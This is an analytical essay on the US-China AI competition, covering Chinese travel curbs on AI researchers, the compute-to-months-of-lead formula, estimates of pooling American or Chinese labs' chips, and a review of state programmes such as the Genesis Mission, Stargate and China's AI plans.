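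China has moved from attracting researchers to holding on to them. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that some AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that by late September the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval too. Officials had become more worried after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal Beijing forced Meta to undo. The Jerusalem Post describes new rules that forbid moving staff in sensitive sectors across borders without approval.

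China's published exit rules are narrower than these reported restrictions. Since 15 September, the government can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan say this provision doesn't allow the government to stop people from traveling merely because of their occupation or employer. The approvals Bloomberg describes appear to depend on occupation or employer, so they must rest on some other authority or on informal pressure. Analysts quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) expect even the written rules to be open to broad interpretation.

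Travel limits keep researchers in the country but may make them less productive, because those who can't attend conferences or visit colleagues learn less. Bloomberg notes that the limits may also lead ambitious engineers to emigrate early in their careers, before they become important enough for officials to stop them.

### Who could work on a national project

A single American project might be unable to employ many of the researchers it was meant to bring together. If the government classified the work, foreign nationals would have to leave it, because American security clearances normally go only to US citizens.

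The NeurIPS figures allow a rough estimate of how many researchers a clearance rule would exclude. In 2022, about 37% of the authors at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, 38% in China and 25% elsewhere, so about 63% had taken it abroad. Some of them are now citizens, but the labs don't publish how many. If a third had become citizens, the rule would exclude about 42% of the whole group, and if two-thirds had, about 21%. Excluded researchers with a first degree from China would make up between 13% and 25% of the whole group.

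The estimate from Anthropic's visa filings is lower. Ellis lists 633 sponsored positions across the company's offices, about 13% of a staff of 5,000. That figure may count some people more than once or include people who have left, but it omits permanent residents, who are foreign nationals but no longer need a visa. It also covers the whole staff, and foreigners are probably more common among researchers than among lawyers or salespeople. A loss of between an eighth and two-fifths of the researchers is about as precise an estimate as the public data allow. The upper half of that range seems more likely for the youngest researchers, who have had the least time to become citizens.

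The government could soften the rule by requiring clearance only for people who handle a model's parameters or its most sensitive results. It could also make exceptions, as the Manhattan Project did for Joseph Rotblat, who worked at Los Alamos while he was still a Polish citizen. But Germany had driven many of that project's foreign scientists out of Europe, and few officials doubted whose side they were on. Congress is unlikely to be as relaxed about several hundred Chinese nationals, and investigators might hesitate even over naturalised citizens with parents in China.

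A Chinese project would have much less trouble with citizenship than an American one, but more with geography. Wu and colleagues found that 93% of the Chinese vacancies with a stated location were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, whereas about 85% of the American labs' vacancies were in San Francisco. Chinese provinces subsidise local companies in the hope of producing a champion, and they would not want its best engineers to move to Beijing. An American project could avoid most of this disruption by staying in San Francisco, but if it moved to a secure site in the desert, it would lose everyone who refused to go.

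### Researchers who direct AI agents

Headcount is a weaker measure of research capacity than it was when MacroPolo began counting. By late 2026, AI agents write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research. Since the agents run on chips, a lab with more compute can add research labour without hiring anyone. America's lead in chips is therefore becoming partly a lead in labour, and China's large supply of young engineers is probably a smaller advantage than the conference figures suggest.

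Mentat compares Anthropic's roughly 5,000 staff with the 32,000 or so Google had when it reached similar revenue. This is weak evidence about research, because Anthropic rents data centres that other companies' employees build and run.

AI agents would also soften the effect of a clearance rule. If a project lost 30% of its researchers, the rest could direct more agents and recover much of the lost coding and routine experimentation, but the people who decide which experiments are worth running would be harder to replace. At DeepSeek, 31 people signed every major paper. An American lab with a core group of similar size could lose a large part of it to a rule that barely changed the lab's total headcount.

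## Turning chips into months of lead

Officials usually talk about a lead in months, while analysts count chips in H100e. An analyst can estimate the lead in months by comparing the models that labs in each country have released, or by working out how long ago the leading lab had as much compute as its rival has now. For the United States and China, the first method gives a lead of three to nine months and the second often gives two years or more.

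### How far behind Chinese models are

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the American frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It scored 337 on an index that puts old and new models on one scale. The first closed model on public sale to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. By December the leading American model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

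A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's parameters. An analyst comparing the same two models would have reported a lag of less than two months in October and three months in December.

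Averaging over many days gives a steadier estimate. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if a near tie doesn't count as catching up. The gap was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that gap is about seven months of progress.

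These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but they are a fair guide to the gap between the countries. On 20 April 2026, for example, Alibaba released a closed model that scored slightly below an open-weight model Moonshot released the same day. Epoch AI compared the countries directly and found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

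The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied the same kind of backward comparison to an index of cyber skills. The best open-weight model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

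Chinese labs may not be especially weak at hacking, though. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in cyber. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so by CAISI's tests it was six months behind in general ability and only four in cyber.

Kimi K3 did much worse, scoring 32.2% overall in a joint British and American cyber assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that one of the tests was whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Converting the gap in scores into months would require the scores of older models. Labs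 can also lower their models' cyber scores on purpose. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before it published the parameters, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

All these measurements leave out models that labs have built but not released, so they probably understate the American lead. If an American lab uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, and a Chinese lab releases its own after one month, a measured gap of three months is really six. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low because leading closed labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial advantage. Nobody outside the labs knows how long either side's delays are.

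The estimated lead also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models trail by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers of open-weight models probably tune them more heavily to the public tests, which would explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another example, a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. With these corrections, five to nine months seems a better estimate of the American lead than three.

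Some well-informed Americans had thought the lead was larger. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, came close to the best American models at least six months sooner than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected. A government that relied on such forecasts would have overestimated its lead, the reverse of the mistake behind the missile gap.

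### The conversion formula

Suppose the leading lab multiplies its compute by g every year and now has R times as much as its rival. After t years of growth, its compute has increased by a factor of g to the power t. The leader therefore had as much as its rival has now t years ago, where g to the power t equals R. Taking natural logarithms (ln) and converting years to months gives:

months of lead = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g

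The best value for g is about 4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold a year through 2025, and the combined compute of the five largest American labs grew 4.2-fold that year, based on the September medians. At that rate, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 20 months (12 × 2.30 ÷ 1.39).

| Compute advantage (R) | Months if g = 3 | Months if g = 4 | Months if g = 5 |
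|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 34 |

With g at 4, every doubling of the compute advantage adds six months to the lead, whether the advantage grows from 2x to 4x or from 50x to 100x. Errors in counting chips therefore matter less than they seem to. If a Chinese lab secretly had twice as many chips as analysts thought, its estimated lag would fall by only six months.

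The formula measures how long ago the leader had as much compute as its rival has today. The time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level depends on the rival's growth rate. China's official capacity target implies growth of about 44% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take more than six years.

The formula's estimate can be far from the measured gap, as it is for Z.ai and OpenAI. Z.ai's research computing cost about 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024, a ratio of about 23 to 1, which the formula converts into 27 months. Yet CAISI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about equal in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is only six months older. For the formula to give six months, Z.ai would need half as much compute as OpenAI, and judging by its accounts, it has far less.

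### Why the measured gap is smaller

Labs keep finding ways to get more out of each FLOP, and a follower can use many of them as soon as somebody publishes them. The formula ignores these gains, because it assumes that a FLOP achieves no more today than it did when the leader was at the same level. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, but Kimi scored 22 points higher on Epoch's index, a gap equal to more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

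The formula can account for shared methods. Suppose better methods triple what a FLOP achieves each year and every lab has them at once. The leader's ability then grows as if its compute were increasing 12-fold a year (4 from chips times 3 from methods). With 12 in place of 4 in the formula, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of 11 months instead of 20. The tripling is only an illustration, and labs keep some methods secret, so the true lead probably lies between the two figures.

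A follower can also distill its rivals' models by training on their answers, which saves much of the work of discovering what a good answer looks like. American labs' measures against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which suggests that distillation was saving Z.ai a good deal of time.

Scarcity has also made many Chinese labs careful about how they use chips, money and staff, according to Grace Shao, an analyst whom Gordon quotes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example. Maier describes it as essentially Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Moonshot therefore got close to the best new American models without repeating the long pre-training run.

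Some of the largest differences between labs have little to do with Chinese efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. The formula would convert that ratio to a lead of 39 months, but Kimi matched Grok's score in less than seven. Epoch AI calls its Grok estimate speculative. OpenAI got a higher score than xAI with about an eighth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's equally speculative estimate for GPT-5, so xAI may simply have used more compute than it needed to reach Grok 4's score.

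American labs also use many of their chips to serve customers. OpenAI uses about half of its chips this way, which by the formula would take six months off its lead over a rival that served nobody. Chinese labs have customers too, and Moonshot had more than its chips could serve. But Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing a model's parameters lets other companies run it on their own chips. A Chinese lab can gain users this way without buying the chips to serve them, though it gives up some revenue.

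### What pooling would add

The same formula gives a first estimate of how much lead a national AI project would gain by merging labs. At the end of 2025, the five largest American labs had about 6.15 million H100e between them, and OpenAI, the largest by median estimate, had 1.74 million. A project with all their chips would have had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, which translates to a lead of about 11 months. Ten to twelve months is a reasonable range, given the margins of error in the lab estimates.

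| Chips pooled at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Months ahead of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest American labs | 6.15 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Everything the five American hyperscalers owned | About 14 | 8 | 18 |
| All Chinese compute, including chips rented abroad | 2.84 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Chips inside China only | 1.82 | 1.05 | Less than 1 |

Taking all the hyperscalers' chips would gain only seven months more than merging the labs, and would stop much other work, such as choosing advertisements and running AI for cloud customers. Many of those chips had also not yet been installed. Stopping service to the public would be simpler. If the other labs split their compute as OpenAI does, this would double the project's research compute and add another six months of lead, but the labs would lose their revenue.

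These are months of growth in compute. The gain in what the models can do would probably be smaller, because a pooled project would get next year's compute early but not next year's methods. If better methods triple the value of a FLOP each year, as assumed earlier, the 11 months would shrink to six.

The gain from pooling may also be falling as OpenAI and Anthropic pull ahead of the other labs. Forecasts for the end of 2026 imply about 7 million H100e for OpenAI and 5 million for Anthropic. If Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have tripled theirs by then and SpaceXAI has kept about 0.8 million, the five labs would have 20.5 million in total. Pooling would then give 2.9 times what OpenAI has alone, a gain of nine months.

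For China, the result depends heavily on chips abroad. Pooling all the chips Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025 would have put a Chinese project four months ahead of OpenAI in compute. Without rented chips, which the US government can cut off, the project would have been about level with OpenAI. Even that overstates its training capacity, because about half the H100e inside China came from Chinese-made chips. If each of those chips does a little over half as much training as its rated speed suggests, as Huawei's newer chips appear to, the total falls to about 1.4 million H100e and the project would have been two months behind OpenAI.

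A pooled Chinese project might still gain more over its own starting point than an American one. ByteDance probably has several hundred thousand H100e, and may have more than any other Chinese lab. If it has 300,000, pooling the 1.8 million inside China would give the project six times as much, worth about 15 months. If it has 600,000, the gain would be nine or ten months. Some of ByteDance's compute is in Malaysia, so a project confined to China would have a smaller starting point and gain more than these figures suggest.

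But the comparison with OpenAI is already a year old. Huawei should add about 0.9 million H100e in 2026. Even if smugglers and other Chinese chipmakers added another 0.9 million, China would have about 3.6 million at the end of the year, roughly half of OpenAI's forecast total. A national project using every chip in China would then be six months behind a single American lab. Letting in the 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong would cut the gap to about four months.

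### Epoch's "AI Manhattan Project"

The most detailed public estimate of what an American project could build is in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an Epoch AI newsletter from July 2025. Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run then known, for xAI's Grok 3, and 10,000 times GPT-4's. They assumed that the government would start the project, combine the companies' chips and spend about as large a share of national income as earlier American crash programmes had. They were neither recommending nor predicting such a project.

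Berg and Ho reached the figure in two ways. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, equivalent to $122 billion today, and Apollo cost about 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the Apollo level, with a fifth set aside for costs other than hardware. They also assumed that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year and that the chips would run for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. These assumptions give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

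For the other estimate, they extended the trend in Nvidia's American sales and got about 27 million H100e, which they said could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. But at 40% of an H100's 8-bit speed, that many would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹, which is closer to the headline figure.

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a 500-fold increase over Grok 3 takes four and a half years. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so the companies by themselves would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2029, about 20 months after Berg and Ho's date. Berg and Ho estimated the acceleration at two years and thought that consolidating the chips would account for about one of those years, by multiplying the largest project's compute four or five times. Lab estimates made since then support a somewhat smaller multiple of three to four.

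Private spending has already far exceeded what Berg and Ho expected the government to arrange. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, three times the Apollo figure. In May, Epoch AI estimated all AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP. An American project on Apollo's scale would therefore have a smaller budget than the companies it took over, and its advantage would have to come mainly from pooling.

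The chips are also ahead of schedule, since the United States has probably already passed Berg and Ho's 27 million H100e, a year before they expected a project to need it. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the country, or 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the world total reaches 50 million at the end of 2026, as recent sales suggest, the American share will be about 36 million.

Their estimate of power looks too low. They calculated that 27 million H100e would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, and that gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. That implies about 3,600 H100e per megawatt. The Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, which uses recent Nvidia chips, runs 1,230 per megawatt, and at that rate the project would need 22 gigawatts. Part of the difference may come from their assumption that chips run at 40% of rated speed. If they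 cut their electricity estimate by the same proportion, they cut it too much, because a chip that achieves 40% of its rated speed still draws much of its full power. Newer chips will need less electricity for the same work, so the project would probably need between 7.4 and 22 gigawatts in 2027.

The companies may find that much power anyway, but spread over many sites. Anthropic has contracted for about 15 gigawatts, and OpenAI expects to have more than 10 in 2027. Berg and Ho chose to test the hardest case, a run at a single location. Colossus 2, which should be among the largest sites in the world in early 2027, will have about 1.8 million H100e, a fifteenth of what Berg and Ho considered.

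A project also wouldn't normally put all its chips into one run. About a tenth of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If a national project did the same, 27 million H100e running for a full year would support a final run of about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third of the projected size. So Berg and Ho's figure is best read as the most the hardware could do.

They also point out that a war over Taiwan, the crisis most likely to prompt a US national project, could cut the country off from TSMC's factories. The project would then have to rely mainly on the chips already in American data centres.

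### What merging would cost

The estimates of 11 months for pooling and two years for a crash programme don't account for the difficulty of merging the labs. The most obvious problem is that the labs use different chips. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use Nvidia's, DeepMind uses Google's TPUs, and Anthropic uses both as well as Amazon's Trainium. A single large training run limited to the first three labs' Nvidia chips would have had 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than twice what OpenAI had. Pooling would then gain about six months instead of 11, or slightly more if Anthropic's Nvidia chips were included. The project could still use the TPUs and Trainium chips for experiments and for serving users, so it wouldn't lose the whole difference.

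Time spent reorganising reduces the lead, because the rival keeps working. If researchers spent half a year moving code to unfamiliar chips, waiting for security clearances and deciding whose model to build on, the 11-month lead would shrink to five months, and the six-month lead for a run on Nvidia chips would disappear. Pooling would also add to the lead only once, because after the initial jump the project's compute can grow only as fast as it can obtain new chips.

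Merging would also end the competition among American labs, which could be its largest drawback, though the effect is hard to express in months. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, OpenAI was ahead, but its best model and those of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another, or less than four months of progress. By December, Anthropic led on Raschka's index. A government that had merged the labs around OpenAI's methods in May might have dropped the work that proved better by the end of the year. But competing labs probably repeat many of one another's experiments, and a merged project could avoid that. How much it would save is unclear, since the labs publish so little about experiments that fail.

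Some experiments can't be hurried, however many chips a project has. Berg and Ho note that a large increase in scale requires smaller trial runs to find problems, and they suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. Going from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ is a 400-fold increase, or between two and three tenfold steps. If each step took a 100-day run and another 100 days to study the results and fix the faults, the full increase would take about 17 months. A project that started in December 2026 would finish in the spring of 2028, after Berg and Ho's date, even if every chip were ready on the first day.

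## Applying the test to the programmes that exist

Neither the United States nor China has merged its frontier labs or pooled their chips. But both governments run large AI programmes, and people have compared at least one on each side to the Manhattan Project. The table lists the main programmes, along with two American ideas that have only been discussed. "Neither" in the last column means the government would probably have acted without a rival.

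| Programme | Start | What the state directs or pays for | Reactive or preemptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan Project-like" programme (US) | Proposed November 2024 | Nothing yet | Preemptive |
| Stargate (US) | January 2025 | Nothing; private investors pay | Not a state programme |
| Genesis Mission (US) | November 2025 | National laboratories, federal data and research grants | Weakly preemptive |
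| Government stakes in AI labs (US) | Discussed from June 2026 | Nothing yet | Neither |
| New Generation AI Development Plan (China) | July 2017 | National goals, backed by subsidies and state investment funds | Reactive |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (China) | 2020 | One research institute | Unclear |
| Eastern Data, Western Computing (China) | 2022 | Where companies build data centres | Neither |
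| AI Plus (China) | August 2025 | Targets for the use of AI | Neither |
| 15th Five-Year Plan (China) | March 2026 | Priorities for every level of government | Reactive on chips, unclear on the rest |
| Chipmaking machines (China) | About 2019 | Laboratories, equipment makers and their engineers | Reactive |

### The commission's proposal

In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, all twelve commissioners urged Congress to fund a race to AGI. Under their proposal, the government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give the goods those companies need a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a company building a data centre for the project could get chips or transformers ahead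 of other customers. The labs would stay separate, which makes the proposal much looser than the Manhattan Project, after which it is named.

The commissioners judged that America led in AI models and total computing power, and that together with its allies it had the advantage in advanced chips. Their description of the two countries as "neck-and-neck" referred to emerging technologies as a whole, including batteries, where China led. Counts of chips and models support their view that America led in AI, so a programme started on these grounds would be preemptive. They wanted to start one because they thought a lead in technologies that reward the first mover would tip the balance of power.

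A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected on the day of publication that the commission was calling for a race on "threadbare evidence". The summary's findings on AI partly support this objection. They describe rapid Chinese progress and many Chinese efforts to build advanced models, some led by the government, but no Chinese crash programme for AGI. However, the commission can put some of what it learns from official briefings into a classified annex, so the commissioners may have seen more evidence than they published.

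It is hard to say whether the commissioners would have wanted an AGI programme without China. Congress created the commission to report on China, so China is the reason for nearly everything the commission recommends. Two years later, Congress has not set up the programme.

### Stargate

Stargate is a private venture, though many people thought it was a government project because President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI. The government contributed no money and gained no say over what OpenAI would train. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to speed up construction and power supply.

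OpenAI said Stargate would secure American leadership in AI, which suggests the US already had a lead to keep. The announcement came a day after DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many Americans China was catching up. But R1 can't have been the cause, because Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a supercomputer called Stargate in March 2024. In any case, the test is about why a government started a programme, and the US government only endorsed Stargate.

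### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the only one of the four American cases that the government runs. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), signed on 24 November 2025, directs the Energy Secretary to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI tools in a single platform. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems to work on, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order gives the department little authority over AI companies, which take part through research agreements, and no power to merge labs or requisition chips.

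By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) rounds the number up to nearly 300. By October the total was 297, after the department added 18 more.

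The Genesis Mission projects are applied science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each. One team will simulate a fusion device, another will enlarge a database of RNA structures, and a third will map underground reservoirs for geothermal power. None of the projects listed is an attempt to build a general model that could compete with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, although officials now call the technology "Super Intelligence". The laboratories mainly use AI, and Dille (2026) reports in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* that they already use agents and that the department wants a broader network of them.

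The budget is also too small for frontier development. If the agencies spent all $5 billion renting chips for a year, at the $1.50 an hour that large customers paid in 2025, they would get about 380,000 H100e. OpenAI had more than four times as many at the end of 2025. But much of the money will pay for scientists, equipment and data instead. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*), and about 70 organisations have joined a consortium.

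Congress has been less generous than the agencies. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. The department is operating at last year's funding level until lawmakers agree on a budget. There is also a dispute over how much of the $5 billion is new money. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

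The founding order never mentions China, though Trump wrote in it that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, reasonably infers that China is the target. But Li, who directs a technology institute at a Chinese state think tank, is wrong to claim that the order acknowledges American science is lagging behind China's. Such an admission would make Genesis a reaction to a Chinese lead. Trump instead wrote of "furthering" American dominance, which implies that America already had it. The mistake matters because analysts like Li help shape what Beijing believes about Washington.

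Genesis is preemptive by the wording of the order, but the label is weak because the programme might well have started without China. The Department of Energy set a goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade, which would be worthwhile whatever China did. When Gil asked for more money in November, he told Wilkinson that the scale had to be right "for the American economy". One interview is limited evidence, but his request resembles how DARPA kept asking for its computing programme after it stopped mentioning Japan.

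### Public shares in private labs

On 5 June 2026, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This sounds closer to a national project than Genesis does, because it concerns the frontier labs themselves, but his reasons had little to do with China. He told reporters, "You make them [the public] a partnership in this revolution." In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) traces the idea to anger among Trump's own supporters about job losses and concentrated power, and to similar arguments from Senator Bernie Sanders.

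Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) adds that Anthropic was not taking part. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that more than two weeks later Trump was still exploring the idea and presenting it as a way for Americans to share in the profits. The stakes would not pool the labs' chips, and since the motive is domestic, they would be neither reactive nor preemptive.

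Others want to go much further. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argued in October that such a dangerous technology shouldn't belong to a few very rich men. But as of early December 2026, there is no public sign of an official plan to merge the labs. If one appears, it may come from this domestic argument rather than from competition with China. An official who had promised to control the AI companies might then cite China to persuade Congress, much as Kahn once cited Japan.

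### The plan that followed AlphaGo

China's first national AI strategy was a reaction to a real lead. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called these victories China's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

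The text of the plan is better evidence of motive than the dates. It acknowledges that China's overall level in AI was still behind that of developed countries, and lists high-end chips and core algorithms among the weaknesses. It also refers to building a "first-mover advantage", which on its own would suggest a preemptive motive. The two statements are compatible, because a country that is behind can still hope to be first to whatever comes next, as the United States did when Kennedy chose the Moon.

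China would probably have had some AI plan without AlphaGo. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* points out that the State Council had included AI in its "Internet Plus" plan of 2015. AlphaGo's matches more likely affected how soon the larger plan came and how ambitious it was.

The science ministry coordinated the plan, and provinces and cities set up research parks and offered subsidies, but the plan put no one in charge of the companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, above the American share of 38%. The plan can't explain all of the rise, since it came out halfway through 2017. China had also been creating an average of 238 government venture funds a year since 2013, and the plan directed this existing system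 towards AI. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent invested too, partly to please the government and partly for their own reasons.

### Institutes and computing networks

Some Chinese state bodies explicitly pursue AGI. The best known is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science and education ministries. It works with Peking and Tsinghua universities, and its director, Song-Chun Zhu, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to lead it. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes BIGAI's task as building agents with basic human mental abilities.

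BIGAI is hard to classify because its stated goals concern the technology rather than a rival. Singer and Sheehan think that in 2020 many in the Communist Party believed China had largely caught up with America in AI, and perhaps overtaken it in some areas. If the institute's backers shared that belief, they were not reacting to an American lead. Either way, BIGAI is one of many institutes and has no authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba.

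The city of Beijing's next step was more clearly reactive. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT showed how far behind Chinese developers were, the city announced support for large models and for "exploring new paths toward AGI". It also promised to bring computing power from several clouds under common management. The aim was to give many developers easier access to chips, which is close to the reverse of pooling.

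The central government has done something similar nationwide. Its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, which the state planning agency launched in 2022, is concentrating data centres in eight hubs. Coastal cities have most of the demand, while western provinces have cheap hydroelectric power, cool weather and empty land. A start-up in Shanghai can train its model in Inner Mongolia. China would have had good reason to do this even without a rival, and the programme began before the export controls of October 2022. It may still make a later national project easier, because officials will know where many of the chips are. It would not by itself allow one giant training run, because the hubs are far apart.

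Local governments also compete to offer developers generous vouchers for renting chips, usually covering 30% to 60% of the cost. American Affairs puts a typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000 and the largest in Hangzhou at $1.1 million. At $1.50 per GPU per hour, even the largest would rent only about 84 H100s for a year. These vouchers can keep a start-up going or pay for adapting an existing model, but they contribute almost nothing to frontier training. Beijing's city government repays 40% of the cost of Chinese-made computing power and 30% of the cost of foreign computing power. The difference is small, but it shows that the city is also trying to find customers for Chinese chips.

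A national fund for the AI industry began with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). Provinces that want some of it usually have to add their own money, and their officials need visible results to win promotion. This produces many competing projects. The fund and the provinces together still spend less than the companies do, since ByteDance alone planned to put more than three times the fund's starting capital into AI infrastructure in 2026.

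### AI Plus and the five-year plan

China's most prominent AI policy is about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for AI Plus, a campaign to bring AI into science, industry, public services and other parts of the economy. The guidelines set a target of 70% "deep integration" in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government hasn't settled how to measure this, and American Affairs treats such Chinese targets as statements of direction. In January 2026 nine government bodies set more concrete aims for manufacturing for 2027, including three to five general-purpose industrial models and 1,000 industrial agents.

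The AI Plus guidelines were probably not a reply to the White House's AI Action Plan, although they came out a month after it. Chinese leaders had announced the campaign in 2024, and according to American Affairs the guidelines mention neither America nor competition. Omitting a rival is weak evidence about motives, as the Genesis order shows, but the contents of the guidelines also suggest a domestic motive. A government worried about weak growth would want its factories and hospitals to use AI whoever had the best models.

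The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous plan. It continues AI Plus, and its drafters also called for breakthroughs in basic theory and for self-reliance in chips. The chip goals respond to a real lead held by America and its allies. The other goals are harder to classify. The drafters wanted China to "seize the commanding heights" of industrial applications, which could mean catching up, pulling ahead or selling more robots. The plan covers an entire economy, and its aims are too varied for a single label.

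### State money in the labs

The state has begun to buy into leading Chinese labs. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes how much Chinese technology companies now depend on state-backed investment. DeepSeek, which had long operated without outside investors, raised nearly $16 billion in one 2026 funding round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part alongside its largest technology companies.

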